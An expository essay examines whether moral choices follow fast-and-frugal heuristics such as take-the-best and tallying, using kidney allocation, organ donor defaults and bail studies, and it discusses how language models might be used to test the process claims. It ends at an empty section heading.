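# Testing whether AI agents make moral choices by simple heuristics

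## What the fast-and-frugal account of moral behavior claims

Fast-and-frugal heuristics are decision rules that use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. Psychologists have studied them since the 1990s as alternatives to methods that weigh all the relevant information, mostly in tasks such as forecasting, medical triage and investment. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer applied the idea to morality. He argues that much of what people do in morally significant situations, from signing a donor card to obeying a cruel order, comes from such rules. On this account, character and deliberate reasoning explain less than people suppose, and the same rule can lead to good or bad conduct depending on the setting.

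The fast-and-frugal account is a claim about how people make moral choices, but an observer usually sees only the choices themselves. Researchers are interested in artificial intelligence because they can give a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) a moral choice, change one detail of the case, and measure the computation that produces the answer. Such tests are useful only if the account makes predictions specific enough for the results to contradict.

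### Satisficing against maximizing

Gigerenzer's opponent is an idea that goes back to the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. To choose between actions, list the possible consequences of each, multiply the value *x* of every consequence by its probability *p*, and add up the products:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The action with the highest expected value (EV) is the rational choice. Moral theories that judge actions solely by their consequences adopted the same pattern, with happiness or welfare as the quantity to maximize.

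The calculation requires a great deal of knowledge. The statistician Leonard Savage called situations in which a person knows every option, consequence and probability "small worlds", and most of life is not like that. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) points out that Savage's own example of a problem outside the theory was planning a picnic, because things can happen at a picnic that nobody could have listed beforehand.

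A heuristic, in Gigerenzer's definition, is a mental process that ignores part of the available information and does not compute a maximum or a minimum. Relying on heuristics is "satisficing", a term from Herbert Simon, whose work in the 1950s began the study of decisions under limited time and knowledge. Gigerenzer then puts forward five propositions:

1. People mostly satisfice in moral matters and rarely maximize, because small worlds are rare.
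2. Satisficing can reach better results than maximizing.
3. The heuristics behind moral behavior are typically general social ones, which also coordinate people where nothing moral is at stake.
4. Moral behavior depends on the mind and the environment together.
5. Changing the environment can improve moral behavior more than trying to change beliefs or virtues.

The account makes the surprising claim that satisficing can beat maximizing, and Gigerenzer's main evidence for it comes from investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best possible mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among his investments. Later researchers compared the two approaches and found that equal division did better, even though the optimizing method had ten years of stock data to learn from. With 50 investments, the optimizing method would need about 500 years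 of data to come out ahead. It has to estimate many quantities from limited samples, and the errors in those estimates hurt performance more than the crudeness of equal division does.

Gigerenzer applies this result to morality by analogy, but the analogy has a gap. Investors agree on what counts as doing well, so one can check which method does better. There is no such agreed measure for choosing which of two patients gets an organ. Gigerenzer acknowledges that the theory, which is meant to describe how people behave and help them reach goals they already have, does not tell them which goals to have.

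The evidence for the claim that moral and non-moral behavior share the same heuristics is more direct. In the German town of Schönau, where green electricity was the default, almost everyone stayed with it, although nearly half had strongly opposed its introduction. In towns where conventional electricity was the default, about 1% chose green. Defaults show a similar pattern in car insurance, which few people think of as a moral matter. Drivers in Pennsylvania got an unrestricted right to sue unless they declined it, and 79% bought the more expensive policy that included it. In New Jersey, the default was the restricted policy, and 30% bought the expensive one. Gigerenzer concedes, though, that nobody knows whether the people who follow defaults in moral matters are the same people who follow them elsewhere.

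### Process and outcome

Heuristics differ from optimizing strategies in their process. A heuristic searches for a few important pieces of information and ignores the rest, while an optimizing strategy computes a maximum from all the information. Which gives better results is a separate, empirical question, and Gigerenzer warns against confusing a strategy's process with the quality of its results.

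The warning matters because one process can produce opposite behavior. Tit-for-tat, for example, is the rule of being kind at a first meeting and afterwards copying whatever the other person did last. Two spouses who both follow it will be kind to each other for years, but a spouse who follows it with a partner who is always nasty will become nasty too. An equal rule can also produce unequal results. If parents divide their time equally among their children every day, two children will each get the same total over the whole of childhood. With three, the middle child gets less, because the eldest and the youngest each have some years with fewer siblings at home.

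Simon wanted models of the actual decision process, as Artinger and colleagues stress, and Gigerenzer follows him. A defender of the fast-and-frugal account therefore has to show that people decide the way the model describes, as well as predict their choices correctly. Not everyone who models decisions accepts this requirement. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as its predictions are accurate enough. On that view, it is fine to treat people *as if* they maximized, whatever goes on in their heads.

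### The organ donor example

Most citizens of the United States and Germany say they approve of organ donation after death, but only about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans had signed a donor card when Gigerenzer wrote. In France and Austria, 99.9% of people counted as potential donors. Austrians are unlikely to be that much kinder than Germans. Lack of information does not explain the gap either, since a campaign in the Netherlands sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million with practically no effect.

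Gigerenzer argues that most people in all these countries follow the same rule: "If there is a default, do nothing about it." An opt-in law makes people donors only if they register, and an opt-out law makes them donors unless they object. Among European opt-in countries, the consent rate was about 4% in Denmark, 12% in Germany, 17% in the United Kingdom and 28% in the Netherlands. Among opt-out countries, it was 86% in Sweden, 98% in Belgium and above 99% in Austria, France, Hungary, Poland and Portugal.

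Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published these figures in 2003 together with an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor there. One group read that the default was not to be a donor, another read that the default was to be one, and a third had to choose with no default. Participants could change the default with one mouse click. The share who ended up as donors was 42% with the opt-in default, 82% with the opt-out default and 79% with no default.

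The default made a large difference, 40 percentage points, but this also means that most people in the experiment would probably have given the same answer under either default. If everyone followed the rule, the two figures would be 0% and 100%. Gigerenzer accepts that some people don't follow it, and suggests that the minority who override a default may be using something like Pascal's calculus or the golden rule.

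*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study with 1,920 participants and found the default effect again. The same participants showed no default effect when asked whether to receive notices about future health surveys, or whether to receive more information about organ donation. A rule of always keeping the default predicts an effect in all three cases. The rule therefore needs a condition specifying when it applies, which no one has yet supplied.

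The evidence is weaker for the policy lesson Gigerenzer drew, that governments could save thousands of lives a year with the right defaults. He cited an estimate that donation was 25–30% higher in opt-out countries, other things being equal. In their review *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) also found more consent and more donation under opt-out laws, but treated the default as one factor among many. Because countries with different laws also differ in other ways, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five places that switched from opt-in to opt-out: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. After accounting for existing trends, which earlier before-and-after studies had not done, they found no immediate or gradual increase in deceased donors.

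Defaults do affect whether people consent to donate, which is what the heuristic is about, but consent on a register is only one step toward a donation. Relatives can still object, and hospitals need trained staff and a way to coordinate transplants. Researchers at Gigerenzer's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, showed that organ donation is no longer a good example of achieving a moral goal by changing the environment.

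### Rules with stated steps

"Do nothing about it" is a very simple rule, and much of the research on heuristics uses rules with more parts. In *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) require a heuristic to be specific enough for a computer program to carry out, and they divide it into three parts. A *search rule* sets the order in which to look at cues, which are pieces of information about a case or an option that may bear on the choice. A *stopping rule* sets when to stop looking. A *decision rule* turns what the search has found into a choice.

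**Take-the-best** is the most studied example. It compares two options by checking cues in a fixed order of importance, stops at the first cue on which the options differ, and decides by that cue alone. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced it as a case of one-reason decision making and tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. For questions like this, the rule naturally orders cues by validity, checking the most valid first. The validity *v* of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives when it separates the options, v = C/(C + W), where C is the number of correct answers and W the number of wrong ones. A moral choice usually has no correct answer to count, so the order can only reflect what the decision maker thinks most important.

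**Tallying** counts the cues in favor of each option and gives every cue the same weight. A variant for judging a single case checks whether the count reaches a threshold. For example, the historian Allan Lichtman predicts that the party in power will win an American presidential election if the answers to at least eight of his 13 true-or-false questions favor it.

The **weighted additive rule** multiplies every cue by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the higher total. Researchers usually test heuristics against this rule.

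A **fast-and-frugal tree** sorts one case at a time into one of two categories. It asks a few questions in order, and each question except the last has one answer that decides the category and one that leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question decide the category. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tree that describes how some people decide whether to forgive someone who has hurt them. It has three questions, and a "no" to any of them leads to forgiveness. The tree's shape matters as much as its questions. Because a single "no" is enough for forgiveness, this tree will tend to err by forgiving people who do not deserve it. A tree that describes bail decisions in London courts leans toward refusing bail, because the magistrates grant it only if none of three cues counts against the defendant.

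### Two patients and one kidney

A single case shows how far these rules can come apart. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models to choose between two patients who both need the only available kidney. In one of their experiments the patients differ in age, drinking and general health, with two possible values for each. Here is one of the pairs those values allow:

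| Cue | Patient A | Patient B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 years old | 70 years old | A |
| Drinking | 5 drinks a day | 1 drink a month | B |
| Health | Skin cancer in remission | No other major health problems | B |

The last column assumes that being younger, drinking less and being healthier all count in a patient's favor, though people may reject that assumption. If it holds, a take-the-best rule that checks age first finds a difference, stops, and gives the kidney to A without checking drinking or health. Tallying counts one cue for A and two for B, so it gives the kidney to B.

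An agent using take-the-best with drinking as the first cue would also choose B, so the claim that an agent uses take-the-best predicts nothing about this pair until someone specifies the order of the cues.

The weighted additive rule can choose either A or B, depending on the weights. With weights of 3 for age, 2 for drinking and 2 for health, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so B gets the kidney. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1 instead, A wins by 4 to 3. This second set of weights is *non-compensatory*, meaning that each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. No combination of lesser cues can then outweigh a more important one, so the rule always makes the same choice as take-the-best.

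### Three claims and their tests

When someone says that people make moral choices by heuristics, they may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the choices fit the rule. To test it, researchers check how many choices the rule predicts, preferably using choices that played no part in setting up the rule and comparing it with a rival such as the weighted additive rule. A good fit can be hard to interpret because Gigerenzer's "adaptive toolbox" holds many heuristics, some of which conflict, and nobody has a complete list. In a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. In one version, a second participant, secretly working for the experimenter, refused to go on. Gigerenzer notes that this could trigger both "do what your peers do" and "follow the authority". In that version, 63% obeyed the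 authority, compared with 70% when nobody refused. Either result would have matched a heuristic in the toolbox. A good fit is therefore meaningful only if the researcher named the rule, the order of its cues and the conditions that trigger it before looking at the choices.

A stronger claim is that people actually decide by following the rule. Someone who gives the kidney to A may have looked at age and stopped, or may have weighed all three cues at 4, 2 and 1. Both processes lead to the same choice, but only the first is take-the-best. The organ donor figures are ambiguous in the same way. A person might keep a default because changing it takes effort, because it looks like advice from the government, or because giving up what they already have feels like a loss. "Do nothing about it" describes the behavior in all of these cases, but the person uses different information in each. Telling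 these processes apart requires evidence about which cues a person considered and whether the others had any influence.

The third claim is that the rule suits the environment, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call *ecological rationality*. To test this, researchers run the rule against its rivals and score the results. Wang and colleagues describe a comparison over 20 real-world prediction tasks, in which take-the-best was on average more accurate than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues. Its advantage was largest where data were sparse. This kind of test needs no human subjects, and its result doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever used take-the-best. It does need a standard of success. A rule for allocating kidneys could be scored by the years of life it saves, but someone would then have to defend years of life as the goal.

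Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for another. This mistake is easy to make when studying people, because researchers have plenty of data on their choices but little access to their thinking.

### What language models and agents make possible

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that calculates which words are likely to come next in a given text. It writes an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that acts in steps. It receives a description of a situation, chooses an action such as filling in a form or sending a message, receives the result, and then chooses what to do next.

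AI agents offer three kinds of access for testing heuristics that people do not. One is exact control of the situation. A human participant arrives with a mood and a memory of the previous question, whereas an experimenter can write every word that a language model receives and restart it from the same text a thousand times. The experimenter can also switch the default on a form and change nothing else. This control covers only the input, because the model retains whatever it absorbed about kidneys and old age in training.

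Another test is cue removal, in which the experimenter deletes a cue, or makes it equal for both options, and sees whether the decision changes. Suppose a model gives the kidney to patient A. If the experimenter makes both patients 30, take-the-best with age first has to move on to drinking, and the choice should switch to B. If the experimenter instead keeps the original ages and removes the health information, the choice should stay with A. A model that passes both checks behaves as take-the-best predicts, but also as the weighted additive rule with weights of 4, 2 and 1 predicts. Cue removal can therefore rule out some decision processes without identifying the one the model uses.

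The remaining kind of access is internal measurement. A model gets from the description of the patients to its answer through a long series of calculations, and researchers who have the model's files can record the numbers at each stage, or change them and see whether the answer changes too. This makes the process claim testable in a way it rarely is with people, but the claim has to be adapted first. Take-the-best stops searching when it finds a difference, whereas a language model takes in the whole description before it answers, so it can't stop before reaching the drinking or the health. The nearest equivalent is that these cues have no effect on the decision once the ages differ.

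Gigerenzer recommended studying moral behavior in groups and natural surroundings as well as in isolated subjects facing hypothetical problems. He also recommended looking at what people do as well as what they report, because they are often unaware of the heuristics that guide them. The two-patient case is the kind of hypothetical problem that worried him. It lists every cue, allows two actions and leaves nothing to find out. A person or AI agent that weighs all three cues there might still rely on a single one when information is missing or hard to obtain.

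## Tests on people and why they leave the process open

Most tests of decision rules use made-up problems, but a few use real court decisions. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, used decisions from two English courts to compare two models of how magistrates decide on bail. One model weighed and combined the relevant facts, as the principles of due process require. The other was a short rule called the matching heuristic, which works like the bail tree described earlier.

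In both courts, the matching heuristic predicted the decisions better. Its cues were the earlier decisions of the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and Dhami described the magistrates as "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If they really were unrelated, the finding is troubling however the magistrates reasoned, because a defendant's liberty depended on something other than the facts of the case.

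How the magistrates reached their decisions is less clear, because two different processes would produce the same record. A magistrate who does what the prosecution asks may have stopped thinking after hearing the request, or may have listened to everything and given the request more weight than all the rest together.

### A second test, in traffic court

Even the claim that the heuristic predicts better depends on how researchers set up the comparison. The matching heuristic checks cues in order for a "critical value" that points toward punishment. It predicts a punitive decision at the first critical value it finds, and a lenient one if it has checked *k* cues without finding any. Dhami tried every possible *k* and kept the one that predicted the most decisions in the sample. The psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that this gave the heuristic an adjustable quantity that the weighted model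 lacked, since the weighted model always had to use every cue.

In *On the complexity of traffic judges’ decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) compared the two models more fairly. They coded 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in an Israeli town for cues such as the seriousness of the offense, the driver's age and ethnicity, and whether the driver came to court. They fitted each model to a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. Both models could now vary in how many cues they used.

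The choice of critical values mattered a great deal. Suppose a court has punished 300 of 400 men harshly and 90 of 100 women. The value that points to punishment is "male" if chosen by number of cases, as Dhami did, and "female" if chosen by proportion. When Leiser and Schatzberg chose by number, a properly weighted model predicted significantly better than the heuristic, but when they chose by proportion, the two did not differ significantly.

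The heuristic matched the weighted model's accuracy using fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted model needed between six and nine. Leiser and Schatzberg find this remarkable, and the heuristic did use remarkably little information. But it predicted only about 60% of decisions correctly, and guessing would have predicted 50%. Two models that are each wrong about 40% of the time can be equally accurate even if neither resembles how the judges decided.

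The measure of punishment may be part of the trouble. A sentence could combine a fine, a suspended license and a prison term, and the researchers had no good way to put these on one scale. They asked four traffic lawyers to rate combinations of punishments, but the lawyers disagreed too much for an average to be meaningful, so the researchers gave the three parts equal weight. They also wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decide.

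### Fairness and kidneys

Laboratory studies avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses the cues. Coenen and Marewski (2009), in *Predicting moral judgments of corporate responsibility with formal decision heuristics*, asked people which of two companies had behaved more fairly in handling the consequences of the financial crisis. They then tried to predict the answers with a weighted additive rule, a form of tallying, and a rule like take-the-best.

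All three rules predicted better than chance for a majority of the participants. Coenen and Marewski reasonably take this as support for modeling moral judgments with formal decision rules. But it doesn't support any one of the rules, because they describe incompatible processes. A person using one of them could not have been using the other two, yet all three predicted the person's answers better than chance.

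An alternative is to ask people how they decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants discussed which facts about a patient matter, chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. Some ranked the facts by importance, some dropped facts to simplify the decision, and some gave patients points for each favorable fact.

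Much of this resembles the fast-and-frugal account, but the participants varied a great deal. Ten of the 20 used a threshold or some other non-linear treatment of a fact. For example, a person might care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Four changed their opinions during the discussion. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of those six said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

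Interviews can reveal rules that a researcher would not have thought to test, but they can't establish that the rule a person describes produced the choice. Someone may choose patient A on an impression and then find a respectable reason. Gigerenzer holds that people are often unaware of their heuristics, so even on his view their explanations can hardly count as proof.

In a follow-up project, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) returned from studying people's explanations to studying their choices. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, they built models with two stages. First, an "editing rule" for each cue simplifies or transforms it. The rule might turn the number of dependents into "none" or "some", ignore the cue, or make each further year of life expectancy count for less. Then another rule combines the edited cues into a choice, perhaps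 by tallying them. The researchers' program learns the editing rules from one person's choices between pairs of patients.

These models predicted people's kidney choices at least as well as earlier kinds of model, and a reader can see what they do. A neural network might also learn somebody's threshold for dependents, but the threshold would be hard to find among thousands of numbers. Cousins and colleagues also call their models "cognitively faithful", but the evidence for this is indirect. They based the form of the models on research into how people decide and on what people say in interviews, then used the choices to fit the details. The choices don't favor this form over another that predicts them equally well.

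### Classifying people by their choices

In 2003, Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published what became a standard method for deciding which rule a person uses. It assumes that the person applies one rule throughout and makes mistakes at a constant rate *ε*. If a rule predicts *h* of a person's *n* choices correctly, the probability of getting exactly that many is

L = C(n, h) · (1 − ε)ʰ · εⁿ⁻ʰ

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick *h* choices out of *n*. The researcher computes this likelihood for every rule, using the error rate that suits the rule best, and classifies the person under the rule with the highest value.

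*Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) gives an example with ten choices. Take-the-best predicts six of them, so its best-fitting error rate is 0.4 and its likelihood is 210 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.25. Tallying predicts eight, so its error rate is 0.2 and its likelihood is 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.30. The person therefore counts as a tallying user, although the evidence favors tallying by only 6 to 5.

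Counting correct predictions would have given the same result here. The likelihood method is better because some rules make no prediction for some pairs. Tallying, for example, makes no prediction when each option has the same number of cues in its favor, and the method then treats the choice as a guess with an error rate of one half. In Bröder and Schiffer's simulations, the likelihood method misclassified fewer than 20% of simulated people who made mistakes in at most a quarter of their choices.

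The method can distinguish between rules only if they predict different choices. If two rules always predict the same choice, their likelihoods are equal no matter how much data is collected.

### Why weights of 4, 2 and 1 copy take-the-best

The kidney example shows how easily this happens. Let *d₁* be 1 if age favors patient A, −1 if it favors B, and 0 if the patients are the same age. Define *d₂* for drinking and *d₃* for health in the same way. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the weighted additive rule compares the patients by the sum

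S = 4d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃

and gives the kidney to A if S is above zero and to B if it is below.

If the patients differ in age, the first term is 4 or −4. Drinking and health together can change the sum by at most 2 + 1 = 3, which can't reverse its sign, so age decides. If the ages are equal but drinking differs, drinking contributes 2 or −2, which health can't reverse because it contributes at most 1. If drinking is equal as well, health decides. Take-the-best would check the cues in the same order, and the two rules agree on every possible pair of patients.

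The same argument holds for any number of two-valued cues, provided that the weights are non-compensatory. The weighted additive rule still multiplies every cue by its weight and adds the results, but it always chooses the option favoured by the first cue on which the options differ.

With weights of 3, 2 and 2, drinking and health together can outweigh age, but this rarely happens. Three two-valued cues allow eight different patients, who form 28 pairs. In 25 of these, the weighted rule makes the same choice as take-the-best. In two more, the patients are the same age while drinking and health point in opposite directions, so their weighted scores tie. Only the pair from the earlier example gives opposite choices. An experimenter who drew pairs at random would see it about once in 28 trials, and a single lapse of attention by the participant could spoil the result.

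A good experimenter would look for a pair of options on which take-the-best and the weighted additive rule disagree, and present it often. Glöckner describes a design in which people choose between two products on the advice of four advisors, who are right 80%, 70%, 60% and 55% of the time. An advisor who is right half the time is no better than chance, so he subtracts 0.5 from each figure to get weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The two rules agree on five of his six types of choice and disagree only when the best advisor opposes the other three. Take-the-best then follows the best advisor, while the weighted additive rule follows the other three because their weights add up to 0.35, which is more than 0.30.

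Repeating that type of choice can show that a person is *not* using take-the-best, because someone who repeatedly lets the three weaker advisors overrule the best one is taking them into account. But a person who always sides with the best advisor may be using take-the-best or may be adding up weights in which the best advisor counts for more than the others combined. As Glöckner points out, the number of people such studies classify as using take-the-best is therefore an upper limit. The number classified as using tallying is also an upper limit, because the weighted additive rule makes the same choices as tallying when its weights are equal.

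The upper limit can be low. Heck (2017) gave 104 people 40 trials of each type of choice and compared several rules, each in a version with a constant error rate and a version in which errors depend on the difficulty of the choice. The study classified 78% of the participants as users of a weighted additive rule and 9% as users of take-the-best, under each of two statistical criteria.

Finer cues can distinguish take-the-best from a weighted additive rule if people compare exact values, but the interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that many people don't. If patients can be any age, strict take-the-best gives the kidney to a patient who is one year younger, even if the other patient is healthier and drinks less. A weighted additive rule would count one year as almost nothing. A participant who sorts patients into "young" and "old", however, is using age as a two-valued cue again, which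 makes the two rules equivalent again.

### Other processes behind the same choices

Psychologists knew of the problem long before take-the-best. In the 1950s, researchers found that they could predict clinicians' judgments with simple weighted sums, and some began to speak as if clinicians added up weights. In 1960 Paul Hoffman suggested calling such models "paramorphic", a term he borrowed from mineralogy, where two minerals may have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Likewise, a weighted sum may reproduce a clinician's judgments but differ in structure from the clinician's thinking. Hoffman's warning against reading weighted sums as descriptions of thought also applies to heuristics.

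The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later put the distinction in terms of computer programs. Two programs are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same steps. For example, one program might find 7 × 8 by adding 8 seven times, and another by looking up the answer in a table. They are weakly equivalent, but the adding program should take longer to find 70 × 8 than 7 × 8, while the lookup program need not. To establish strong equivalence, researchers need evidence besides the answers, such as how long the answers take. A claim about the process behind moral choices is a claim of strong equivalence, but a record of choices, however long, can support only a claim of weak equivalence.

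Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a process that makes use of this gap. In their *parallel constraint satisfaction* model, the mind works as a network in which every cue and every option is a node. The kidney case would have nodes for age, drinking, health and each patient. Each cue sends positive activation to the node of the patient it favors and negative activation to the other, and the two patient nodes inhibit each other. Activation also flows back, so the patient node with more activation strengthens the cues that favor that patient and weakens those that don't. The network repeats this cycle until the activations stop changing, and the patient whose node has the higher activation gets the kidney.

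The network makes essentially the same choices as a weighted additive rule. It uses every cue, but it can be quick and requires no deliberate calculation. A quick decision therefore doesn't show that someone used only a few cues. A magistrate who decides within minutes might be using one cue or automatically combining a dozen.

Because the models predict the same choices, Glöckner extended Bröder and Schiffer's method to include decision times and confidence ratings. The models differ most clearly when the best advisor opposes the other three. Someone using take-the-best should decide quickly in this case, because the first cue settles the choice, and should slow down only when the first cues are tied. The network should be slowest in this case, because it takes many cycles to resolve the conflict. Someone who deliberately adds up weights does the same amount of arithmetic every time, so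 that model predicts no differences in decision time.

In Glöckner's simulations, the extended method could tell these processes apart if the differences in time and confidence were large enough. But it requires more assumptions. Researchers must predict how long each rule's steps take and how sure its user will feel, and the full model has seven quantities to estimate, compared with one in the original. If the method rejects take-the-best, either the rule or the assumption about its timing could be wrong.

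Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) studied Bayesian models that use all the information but start with expectations about how cues relate to outcomes. These expectations are called a prior, and the stronger the prior, the less the data can change it. They proved that the models become tallying or take-the-best as certain priors grow infinitely strong. With no prior, the same models become ordinary regression. Heuristics and regression are therefore two ends of one scale, and in their simulations the best predictions always came from models between the two.

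Parpart and colleagues' analysis bears on the argument that take-the-best predicts well because it ignores information. They attribute its success to built-in expectations that roughly match the environment, and find that giving information less weight works better than discarding it. They deliberately did not address how people carry out the computation, so their proof doesn't show that anyone uses Bayesian inference. The proof does mean that even choices that match take-the-best perfectly could come from a process that uses every cue.

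A rival account shares one of Gigerenzer's main ideas, that moral choices need no special moral mechanisms. Osman and Wiegmann (2017), in *Explaining Moral Behavior*, argue that general principles of judgment and choice can explain these choices. But they base their minimal model on the values people attach to their options, which is closer to weighing than to one-reason decision making. Evidence that people decide about kidneys and car insurance in the same way would therefore not favor heuristics in particular.

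### Watching people look things up

If choices can't separate the processes, researchers can also observe what people do before they choose. *The role of process data* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) describes several ways to do this, including recording eye movements, asking people to think aloud, and hiding each piece of information behind a box on a screen. In Mouselab, a well-known program that uses such boxes, participants open a box by moving the mouse over it, and the computer records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long.

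Two patients and three cues would require six boxes. A participant who uses take-the-best with age first should open the two age boxes, see that the ages differ, and choose without opening the other four. A participant who scores each patient should open all three boxes for A and then all three for B. These patterns differ even when the weights are 4, 2 and 1, where both strategies produce the same choices.

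*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) used this kind of evidence against the *priority heuristic*, a rule for choosing between gambles that Gigerenzer had proposed with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig. A person who follows the rule first compares the gambles' worst outcomes. If these are too similar, the person compares their probabilities, and after that the best outcomes. Such a person should mostly move from one gamble to the other. Johnson and colleagues found that people often moved between an outcome and its probability, as they would if combining the two.

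Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2008) replied in *Postscript* that people have to read a problem before they can apply any rule to it. A pair of two-outcome gambles contains eight pieces of information. Reading them in the natural order takes seven moves, four of which go from an outcome to its probability. After adding the moves needed to make the choice, they calculated that between 42% and 50% of moves should be of this kind for someone using the priority heuristic, compared with 57% for someone computing expected utility. Frequent moves between outcomes and probabilities are therefore to be expected even from people who use the heuristic, and Mouselab data don't show when people stop reading and start choosing.

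The reply is fair, but it removes the most distinctive prediction of a rule that stops early, which is that people leave some boxes shut. If people read everything before applying the rule, the heuristic's defenders are left claiming that some of what people read doesn't affect their choice. A record of which boxes people open can't test that claim, because a participant who opens the box for health may give health great weight, a little weight or none.

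The boxes may also change the process they are meant to record. Glöckner argues that opening one box at a time forces people to take in information piece by piece and prevents the quick overall impressions that automatic processes depend on. A person who would have combined all the cues at a glance may use a simple rule instead because combining them has become harder. Eye tracking interferes less, but it also shows only where people looked.

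The choice of method seems to influence the answer. Brandstätter and colleagues reviewed older studies of gambles and found that think-aloud reports gave the most support to comparison by one reason at a time, Mouselab gave the least, and eye movements fell in between. In one of those studies, participants compared gambles reason by reason in about half of their eye movements but in more than two thirds of their spoken reports. Brandstätter and colleagues conclude that people often compare reasons in the way the priority heuristic assumes. That seems right, though none of these records shows the process directly.

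Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues recommend combining several methods and stating in advance what each process would look like in the data. They also observe that when people's choices fit a theory but their spoken thoughts do not, researchers tend to trust the choices and dismiss the thoughts. That is sensible if the theory is only meant to predict choices, but a theory about process has to explain both.

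### What defenders of heuristics reply

In the 4-2-1 equivalence, the choices fit both rules and so seem to favor neither. Defenders of heuristics disagree, because a weighted additive rule matches take-the-best only after someone has adjusted its weights. With other weights it could have matched tallying or neither. Brandstätter and colleagues argue that fitting adjustable quantities to data is an inadequate test of a model, because a flexible model can fit accidents of the sample. The priority heuristic has nothing to adjust, so it could easily have failed to fit the data. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that research testing heuristics directly against other models, while allowing for individual differences, has provided evidence that people adapt their heuristics to the situation.

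This is a good reason to prefer the heuristic for prediction, other things being equal. It is a weaker reason to believe that the heuristic describes the process, since the mind may be more complex than the shortest rule that fits its decisions. Moral heuristics also usually have adjustable parts. The priority heuristic fixes the order of its reasons for everyone, but take-the-best has six possible orders for three cues in a kidney decision, and almost 40 million for the eleven basic cues in the traffic files. Dhami, like Leiser and Schatzberg, had to infer the order from the decisions.

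Defenders also reply that nobody should expect one heuristic to explain every choice. They think people use specialized heuristics, each for a limited range of problems, so a heuristic that fails on some problems may still be in use on others. Brandstätter and colleagues accept that defenders must therefore state what triggers each heuristic and so predict where it will appear. They add that proponents of single-formula theories must likewise predict which settings the formula needs in each situation, and have rarely done so. The same problem applies to the weighted additive rule. If a person seems to use weights of 4, 2 and 1 in one study and 3, 2 and 2 in the next, the rule doesn't explain the change.

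### Practical limits of testing people

Better experiments could settle some of this by using pairs on which the rules disagree, repeating them often, measuring response times and eye movements, and classifying each person separately. But people are poorly suited to so much repetition.

Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues estimate that a questionnaire study yields perhaps a hundred data points per participant. Glöckner's design shows six types of choice ten times each, and only ten of these 60 trials separate take-the-best from the weighted additive rule. The design also covers just one set of weights and one order of cues. Testing the other orders would take many more trials, and if the problems are about who gets a kidney, few participants will consider the last pair as carefully as the first.

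Spreading the trials over many people doesn't make up for having too few per person. In a group where everyone uses take-the-best, 40% might check age first, 30% drinking and 30% health. When age favors patient A and the other two cues favor B, 40% of the group will choose A. When age and drinking favor A, 70% will. The group's percentages would look like the choices of one person who weighs the cues at 4, 3 and 3 and chooses each patient with a probability proportional to the score, even though nobody in the group weighs the cues. This is why Gigerenzer and Brighton insist on analyzing individuals, and why a shortage of trials per individual is such a serious problem.

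Repeating a pair also creates a problem, because a participant who recognizes it may repeat the earlier answer to be consistent, and the second answer then adds no information about the rule. Practice can also change the rule. Leiser and Schatzberg cite experiments by Robert Nosofsky and Bryan Bergert in which people with long training learned to treat combinations of cues as single new cues. People may also change their minds about moral questions, as four of the 20 participants did within one interview about kidneys. Keswani and colleagues also cite earlier studies that gave people the same moral scenario at different times and found their preferences unstable. A researcher who sees two different answers to one pair can't easily tell whether the person made a mistake, switched rules or came to a new view.

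Finally, an experimenter who leaves a cue out of a description can't stop participants from inferring it. If the description doesn't mention health, a participant may assume that a 70-year-old is frailer than a 30-year-old and choose the younger patient partly for that reason. Her choice would then look like a response to age alone. Telling participants to assume equal health helps only if they can do it, and they may be unable to say whether they did. Nobody can return a participant to her state of mind before she read about the first patient, or remove her beliefs about old age and health without changing the rest of her thinking.

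## Choice experiments that vary the cues given to language models

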